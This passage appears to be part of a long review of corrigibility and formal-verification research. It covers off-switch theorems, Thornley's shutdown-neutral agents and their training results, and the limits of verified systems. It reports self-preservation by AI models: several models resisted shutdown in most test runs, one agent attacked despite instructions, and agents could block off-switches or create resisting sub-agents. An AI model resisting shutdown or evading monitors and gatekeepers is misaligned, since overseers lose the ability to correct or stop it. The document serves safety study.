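Nayebi considers an agent that maximises a weighted sum of goals, and proves that in a one-round game every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. It puts all of these before doing well on the task.

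The proof depends on gaps between the weights. Suppose B is 1, the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and any impact at all incurs the full penalty of −1. Take an agent that acts without approval and make it wait instead. Its deference rises from −1 to +1, which is worth 14. At worst, it also goes from truth to lies (a loss of 8), incurs the impact penalty (3) and falls from the best task result to the worst (2). These losses add up to 13, so waiting still wins by 1. In general, this step requires

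2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The same method shows that an agent never does better by lying, since telling the truth gains it 8 and loses it at most 5. It also does better by avoiding impact, which gains it 3 and loses it at most 2.

The result improves on the original game because it holds however confident the agent is and however often the clerk makes mistakes. But the objective already includes the desired behaviour, and the theorem shows how much weight that behaviour needs, so the result is less surprising than it may sound. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If a careless clerk approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent will carry out harmful payments.

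A second theorem allows for errors. Let ε be the planner's shortfall from the best possible score plus four times the largest error in the learned utilities. The margins by which waiting, honesty and low impact win are Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, and

P(failure) ≤ ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so an ε of 0.01 gives a failure probability of at most 2.3%. The July 2025 abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible situation. Nobody can establish such a limit from a sample of cases, particularly if someone is looking for cases where the learned utilities are wrong.

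### Does the guarantee survive more steps?

Nayebi's third theorem covers T rounds, in which the agent can also create other agents that inherit its utilities. A reward one step later counts only γ times as much as one now. Waiting for approval today might lead to worse rewards later, so each margin has to exceed the largest possible later loss,

ε₀ = 2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

This condition is much more restrictive than it looks. Nayebi's appendix says designers can meet it for γ below 1/3 in the best case, but a short calculation that is not in the paper gives a lower limit. The third margin is at most α₄. The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition therefore requires

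α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ)

which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The appendix gets 1/3 by raising α₄ alone, but the three weights above it have to rise too. With the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, γ must be below 1/41.

For larger γ, Nayebi suggests *reward clipping*, which limits rewards to a narrower range. This can't help much if the same range applies at every step. One step can then gain at most the width of the range, while later steps together can lose up to γ/(1 − γ) times that width, so the argument fails once γ reaches 1/2. An agent with γ below 1/9 values a reward ten steps away at less than a three-billionth of its full value, so it could hardly plan a week's work.

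The error bound has a second problem. The theorem multiplies the error by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

With γ below 1/9, this factor is more than 435 million at ten steps and about 4 × 10¹¹³ at the 120 steps of the invoice task. To keep the bound below 1% for ten steps, the combined error would have to be over 40 billion times smaller than α₄. The factor is so large because late misbehaviour barely affects the discounted total, so a planner can be nearly optimal overall and still misbehave at step ten. If the theorem required the planner to be nearly optimal from every step onwards, the bound would grow only in proportion to T, but the limit on γ would remain.

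The theorem has two further parts:

- **Loss of control.** A meter L runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If no action raises it on average, the chance that it ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Even for λ = 1, this is 61% after one step and 99.5% after 100, so it offers almost no assurance. A standard inequality would do better. If the meter starts at 0.05 and can't fall below zero, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most 5%, however long the run. But the assumption that no action raises it does most of the work.
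- **Net benefit.** The agent is sure to leave people better off only if the expected task utility is at least B in every situation. Since B is also the maximum, the task would have to go perfectly throughout, and the formula then allows no error at all.

These formulas come from the July 2025 version. Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and its abstract now describes "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". In later slides, Nayebi notes that people can now quantify failure probabilities, and that whether these are acceptable depends on the deployment. For ten steps or more, the July bound is too loose to help with that decision. Nayebi also recommends repeated, efficient audits, but these could easily miss a rare trigger, such as the 100-bit formula described earlier.

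The one-step theorem is exact, but the multi-step guarantee is too weak for long tasks. The guarantee also counts any action without approval as a failure. An agent making one call a minute would have to ask permission 10,080 times a week to meet it perfectly, so it would not be a long-horizon agent. Measuring each safety property separately and giving it enough weight to outrank the task is still a sensible design principle.

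### How strong is the case that agents will resist?

Thorstad questions whether existing arguments show that it is difficult to make agents shut down on request when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The oldest argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of them.

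The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance, and notes that nothing important was at stake in the task.

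Thorstad also examines a theorem Thornley published in 2024. Under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will care whether it obeyed. A second theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training places no constraint on behaviour in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

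These are good objections to the claim that shutdown has been shown to be difficult, but they don't show that it will be easy. Thorstad's reply to Thornley relies on agents taking emphatic requests seriously. In the replay of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after being explicitly told not to. Whether to prepare for agents that ignore such requests depends largely on how burdensome the precaution would be.

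### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), in case their other goals turn out wrong. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A POST agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a five-step one, however good or bad either is.

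No single utility score can represent such preferences, but they are not absurd. Thornley compares them to those of someone who would pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but would always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

A natural worry is that the agent would also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so its real choices are between different probabilities of the same lengths. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

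| Choice | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the choices separately for each length, and allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns. Resistance would only make the longer run more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer longer runs. Thornley assumes that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference among them, just as nobody would bribe an ice cream seller to rig a draw between flavours they don't rank. He calls this property *Neutrality*. He then proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is better at one length and no worse at any other.

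This theorem has no horizon T, and it holds even if the agent's goals are bad. Thornley argues that resisting almost always uses up time, energy or computing power, but he discusses several exceptions. An agent could build a factory on top of the off-switch simply because that was the most convenient place, so people need several ways to shut it down. The agent could also create other agents that resist. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers acknowledges that POST by itself doesn't guarantee against this, but expects that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide the attempt.

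A subtler exception arises if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent therefore expects 10 paperclips, not 2, if it resists and survives. Resisting is now better in one column and worse in the other, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley's stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, adds up the value at each length and ignores the probabilities. It is meant to let agents invest, for example by giving up $1 now for $3 later. But if paperclips count equally at both lengths, the totals here are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing, so the agent resists. Thornley expects it to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. This is a plausible argument about likely behaviour, but it isn't part of the proof.

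### Training for neutrality

To train such agents, researchers repeat the same task many times and reduce the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i as

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long run in the first two of 32 rounds, the factor in the third is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley et al. first tested this reward on simple agents in small grid worlds, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic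 Choice*.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on grids of up to 25 cells, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. On new grids, the agents collected about three-quarters of the coins available for the episode length they chose. This was 11% or 18% better than ordinary training, depending on the algorithm.

The latest results include two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer trajectory 99.5% of the time, and afterwards 48.7%. The researchers then offered the models a kind of choice that was not in the training data, in which they could pay a cost to make a longer run more likely:

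| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging evidence that the training has the effect Thornley predicted, but it is far from a guarantee. An agent with a 30% chance of interfering at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97% chance of interfering at least once. Having the agent always choose its most likely option would help a great deal. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better result at every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule. All the prompts were short multiple-choice questions, and the researchers have not yet tested agents that use computers.

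### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax". A POST agent presses a button only half the time, even if pressing it would give the agent time to collect a thousand more coins. He compares this to the reasoning of a tax-dodger who thinks he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail.

The random choice arises mainly in these simple grids, since Thornley expects capable agents in the real world to face uncertain outcomes and to make long-term investments. But part of the drawback remains. Suppose the invoice agent's server lease expires on Wednesday and renewing it costs €5. A neutral agent won't spend the €5 merely to keep itself running, even if the firm would gladly pay to have the work finished. Someone else has to renew the lease, and a task lasting several weeks may involve many such jobs.

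*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, aims to avoid the loss of performance. It converts nearly any goal into a corrigible version, using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up. An agent that already plans on this basis gains nothing by giving something up to prevent a change. The agent is corrigible only through channels people have designated in advance, so a firm would have to make sure those channels still worked when it needed them.

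## Do proofs about a formal model hold in the real world?

A theorem about an agent's goals cannot show that a shutdown channel will still work when someone needs it, because the channel consists of servers, cables and people, and a proof covers only a mathematical description of them. Critics argue that such descriptions will not be good enough for the AI risks people worry about most. Their case is strong for biology and human behaviour but weaker for systems that people designed.

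### What the critics argue

One success of formal verification is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. But they proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke, as Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore only reduce a 50% risk of failure to about 40%.

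Dickson expects proofs about the main threats from AI to fail because of the same gap. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it in a complete human body for years. A leading cell simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating that many cells for a week would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple and never affected one another.

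A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 trillion gigabytes. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a genuine photo can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and nobody knows in advance who will see it.

Even if a proof is correct, a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one the proof describes, since its chips may contain a defect or a secret back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

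Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), adds that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. Proving things about a world model instead would still require showing that the model is accurate. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. He estimates that proving synthesised DNA harmless would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in humans does. He likes verified software but doesn't think it can replace other safety work, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks and a simple loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out.

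### Narrower claims and conservative models

Proponents agree with some of this. Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Omohundro added a comment. Both accept that nobody can verify today's large networks, so the guarantees they propose would cover a gatekeeper instead.

Omohundro also denies that he and Tegmark wanted a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. Omohundro and Tegmark did call for designs that are "provably safe for humans" in their 2023 paper, so Hatfield-Dodds had read it fairly. But the narrower claim is much better, because it requires a proof about a machine instead of the human body. If the board lists a dangerous sequence by mistake, the proof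 will not reveal the error.

Dickson also reads the guaranteed safe AI framework as a promise of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a limit on the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but the limit still depends on the formal model.

Ammann's main answer is that a model can be true without being exact. If a model gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a machine's temperature, it is right as long as the machine stays cooler than that, and nobody needs to know the machine's exact starting temperature. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, which means it allows everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't.

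It is hard to keep the limits narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a sensor gives the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and the possible error grows by 0.5 degrees an hour until the next reading. After a day without readings, the possible error is about 12 degrees either way, and after a week it is about 84. If the error doubled every hour instead, it would pass 100 degrees in ten hours. Ammann therefore restricts the approach to fields that scientists understand well and are not dominated by chaotic behaviour.

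She also relies on a run-time gatekeeper like Dalrymple's, and on a monitor that switches to a backup controller if new data depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But a monitor can detect a departure only after it has begun, so it helps only if there is still time to act and a safe action to take.

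Ammann uses a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind to show that simple models can be good enough. Its designers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, including all of those against beginners. She notes that nobody has proved a limit on this approximation's error. The robot is therefore good evidence that rough models can produce skilful behaviour, but not that they can support a guarantee.

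Ammann argues that cryptography can address the worry about identifying the right machine by tying a certificate to a particular device. The buyer would then have to trust that nobody has tampered with the device's hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced, called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. His complaint is partly justified for long-horizon agents. Ammann considers power grids and supply chains suitable for guarantees, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. An agent that spends its week reading and answering email mostly does work of the unsuitable kind. A gatekeeper can still limit the agent's payments and deletions, but not how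 its messages affect their readers.

### How a verified system can still fail

A system can pass every formal check and still do harm. The table sorts the causes into five kinds, with examples for the invoice agent.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The rule forbids paying an invoice number twice, but a supplier sends the same bill under two numbers |
| Missing effect | A failed payment blocks €300 in the account for a week, and the model leaves this out |
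| False assumption | The proof relies on a clerk to phone about changed bank details, but the clerk only sends an email |
| Faulty checker | The verifier crashes, and the payment software treats the missing answer as approval |
| Changed world | The bank introduces a new fee the day after the proof |

The best evidence on how often such things happen is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications and three in the verification tools. The other 11 were in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system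 and the network.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program had code to recognise repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. In a bank, that version could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers answered that they knew about the omission and had never counted exactly-once execution as part of the guarantee. So experts can disagree about what the same specification guarantees.

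One of Chapar's example programs had a simpler mistake. It should have checked that a photo was available once the post announcing it had appeared, but the programmer tested the post instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

Other bugs came from effects that the proofs left out. When a message was too large to send, a library function used by Chapar kept the first part in memory and could attach it to the next message, so servers could store data that no user had sent. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code used a kind of memory that the proof left out, and it crashed the server when one copy of the data had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. At one request a minute, a copy would have to be offline for almost a year to trigger this bug, so a week-long test would have missed it. Two other Verdi bugs appeared at about 200 and 2,500 missed requests, which would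 take about three hours and two days at the same rate.

Several assumptions about the network and the disk were also false. Chapar's method needed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the system used one that can lose or duplicate them. A single lost message could leave users with old data indefinitely. Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

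The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's checking tools. The verifier printed an error count, followed by a second message if the program that searches for proofs had crashed. The build tool read only the first message, so after a crash it accepted any program, even one containing the statement that false is true. The published package included incompatible libraries that caused this kind of crash. The serious tool bugs were all outside the core that reasons about proofs, so a small, trustworthy core is not enough if the software around it misreports the result.

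Proofs that only people have checked are less reliable. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) mentions EPaxos, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Its designers published a formal specification and a hand-written safety proof, but somebody found a safety bug several years later.

Verification clearly did some good, though. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the notoriously difficult rules the computers use to agree with one another. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems were larger and had far more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But verified protocols should have fewer bugs, because a verified part can break its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the checker misses that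 same mistake.

Most of the bugs were at the boundary between the software and something outside it, which an agent crosses with every tool call. Proof alone won't prevent bugs there. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this boundary that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a *kernel*, the central part of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware and keeps programs apart. It is one of the best-known pieces of verified software, and its developers publish a list of what they have not proved. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these items:

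- About 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the system are correct.
- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets stay secret, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. The proof does not cover *timing channels*, in which a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes. If two agents share a computer and one holds confidential data, the proof doesn't rule out the other learning something about that data this way.

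The list also contains an example of an outdated proof. The developers once proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct, but the current proofs leave that code out. *ProofCoder* (2026) explains that when a program or its specification changes, someone may have to adapt the proof or write a new one.

A list like this is still useful, because people can review a few specific assumptions much more easily than thousands of lines of code. The developers say that anyone worried about the proof should worry about these assumptions first. More work can remove some of them. On several types of processor, for example, people no longer need to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, because an automatic tool verifies its output. But a cosmic ray can change a bit of memory however good the proof is, and the developers accept that "there are no absolute guarantees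 about the physical world".

PC2's assumptions about hotels and payment providers are harder to review than seL4's assumptions about 340 lines of code, because engineers can inspect code but not a decision that a hotel manager hasn't made yet.

### Proofs are becoming cheap

In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but he expected its help with the harder work of modelling and specification to come too late. He was right about theorems, where progress has been very fast. In early 2025 Ammann cited a rise in scores from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems for automated provers. By October 2026 AI systems could solve almost all the problems in several such benchmarks, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026).

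AI can now also do large verification projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. Without human help, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules and the 217 lemmas that verify parts of the standard library of the programming language Rust. The new system also proved all 318 lemmas in another project, where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight.

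Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them all, but people do need to know exactly which properties Claude proved.

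AI is also reducing how much people must take on trust. In October the security company Zellic published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete Linux program of a common type. AI models helped to build the proof, guided by human experts. Because the proof is about the machine code, it doesn't rely on a bug-free compiler (Leip, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

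Some evidence now supports Omohundro's advice to design systems so that people can verify them. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had AI models plan a program and its proof together, instead of writing the program first. This raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two alternatives. It helps because two programs that compute the same thing can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by keeping a running maximum, but the proof then needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value. A program that compares the first number with the largest of the rest needs no such lemma.

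A machine-checked proof is strong evidence only if people know what it proves. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written Lean code is informative, but only after some further tests, which nobody had yet done systematically for OpenAI's papers. Lean also had a *soundness bug* this year, the kind of bug that can let a checker accept a false proof.

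### Do AI-written specifications say what people meant?

The evidence on specifications is much less encouraging. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was valid in form and consistent with the written requirement. In a smaller number of cases, the verifier approved the faulty program. Of the GPT-5.5 specifications that allowed this, 82% followed the faulty program instead of the requirement, and the rest were too weak.

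Suppose the firm requires a balance of at least €1,000, but a programmer types €100 by mistake. A weak specification might require only that the balance never falls below zero, while one based on the faulty code would require at least €100. The program would pass verification either way, but the second specification looks more convincing because it matches the code precisely. One precaution is to write the specification before the program exists, or to have a model that can't see the program write it.

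Another precaution is to translate the formal specification back into plain English and compare it with the original requirement. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model writes the translation without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two. Amster and Baker have also collected 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements for testing such tools. This kind of comparison can catch a wrong number, but not a rule that the firm forgot to ask for.

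Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check directly whether a specification captures the intended behaviour of a real library, so they use three indirect tests. The original program's behaviour must satisfy the specification, deliberately altered versions must fail it, and an AI reviewer looks for trivial rules. Fonseca and colleagues had already used the second test on IronFleet. Their tool disabled random pieces of the program until it found a version that no longer recognised repeated requests but still satisfied the specification. The average number of attempts ranged from 18 to 8,015, depending on the part of the program.

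Formal verification practitioners now see specification as the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal models and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) likewise concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever.

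AI could also help write world models, and Ammann wants it to, as long as people can audit the result. A guarantee requires limits on the model's errors that hold even for the plans an agent would score highest, so it isn't enough for the model to predict well most of the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a model scores 999 plans out of 1,000 correctly but overrates the last one so much that it ranks first, an agent that looks for the highest score will choose the one plan the model is wrong about. Errors can also accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead.

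### A payment system, a power grid and a laboratory

Whether a guarantee can hold for weeks depends on how well people know the system's rules, whether they can measure its state, and what they can do when their model of it turns out to be wrong.

| | Payment system | Power grid | Biology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Written by people, mostly as software | Well-understood physics, plus weather and demand | Partly unknown |
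| State | Exact balances | Frequent sensor readings | Largely hidden inside living cells |
| Fallback | Freeze payments | Cut off some customers | None once a dangerous organism has escaped |
| Realistic guarantee over weeks | A limit on total spending | Limits on load, renewed with each new reading | A limit on what the machines will make |

A formal model of payments is good because banks built the payment system to follow exact rules. A proof that total spending stays within a limit can hold for a month without anyone renewing it, as long as every payment goes through the gatekeeper and the bank doesn't change its rules. The firm can also compare its ledger with the bank's balance every midnight and freeze payments if they differ. If the bank separately enforces a limit of €2,000 a day, an error that this comparison catches costs at most €2,000 in payments. Neither the proof nor these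 checks show that the recipients are honest.

**Electricity.** A model of the grid has to allow for millions of people, but it can treat them as a group. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a typical variation of 1 kilowatt, independently of one another. Their total demand is about 1 gigawatt and typically varies by only 0.1%. But a cold evening can raise everyone's demand at once, so the model also has to assume a limit on how cold it can get. Line failures aren't always independent either, because a storm can break several lines at once.

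For these reasons, a single proof for a whole month would need very wide limits. An operator could instead use the latest readings every hour to certify the next hour. If something unforeseen breaks the model's limits in one hour out of 10,000, independently of other hours, the chance of at least one such hour is 1.7% in a week and 6.5% in four weeks. During such an hour, the grid depends on its fallback, and even a planned power cut can hurt people.

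**Biology.** Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences could work for weeks, because it restricts a synthesiser and doesn't require a model of the body. The list would have to account for what a laboratory can assemble from permitted pieces, and it would not apply to a synthesiser elsewhere that has no gatekeeper.

Ammann's alternative is a conservative test of whether a virus can infect people. It would model every pair of one viral protein and one protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. This needs far less computation than simulating a body. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a sound test. But the test might not be sound, because most strains of HIV need two different human proteins to enter a cell, and checking one human protein at a time could miss them. It would also miss DNA that someone inserts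 directly into a cell, which is one of Dickson's examples. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan, which adds a store of antibodies against each potential threat, is too hard for current technology.

Living material also changes when the agent does nothing. A payment ledger stays the same until someone makes a payment, but a culture of bacteria keeps growing and mutating over a weekend. A guarantee lasting several weeks could therefore cover which sequences a laboratory's synthesiser makes, but not what is growing in its incubators.
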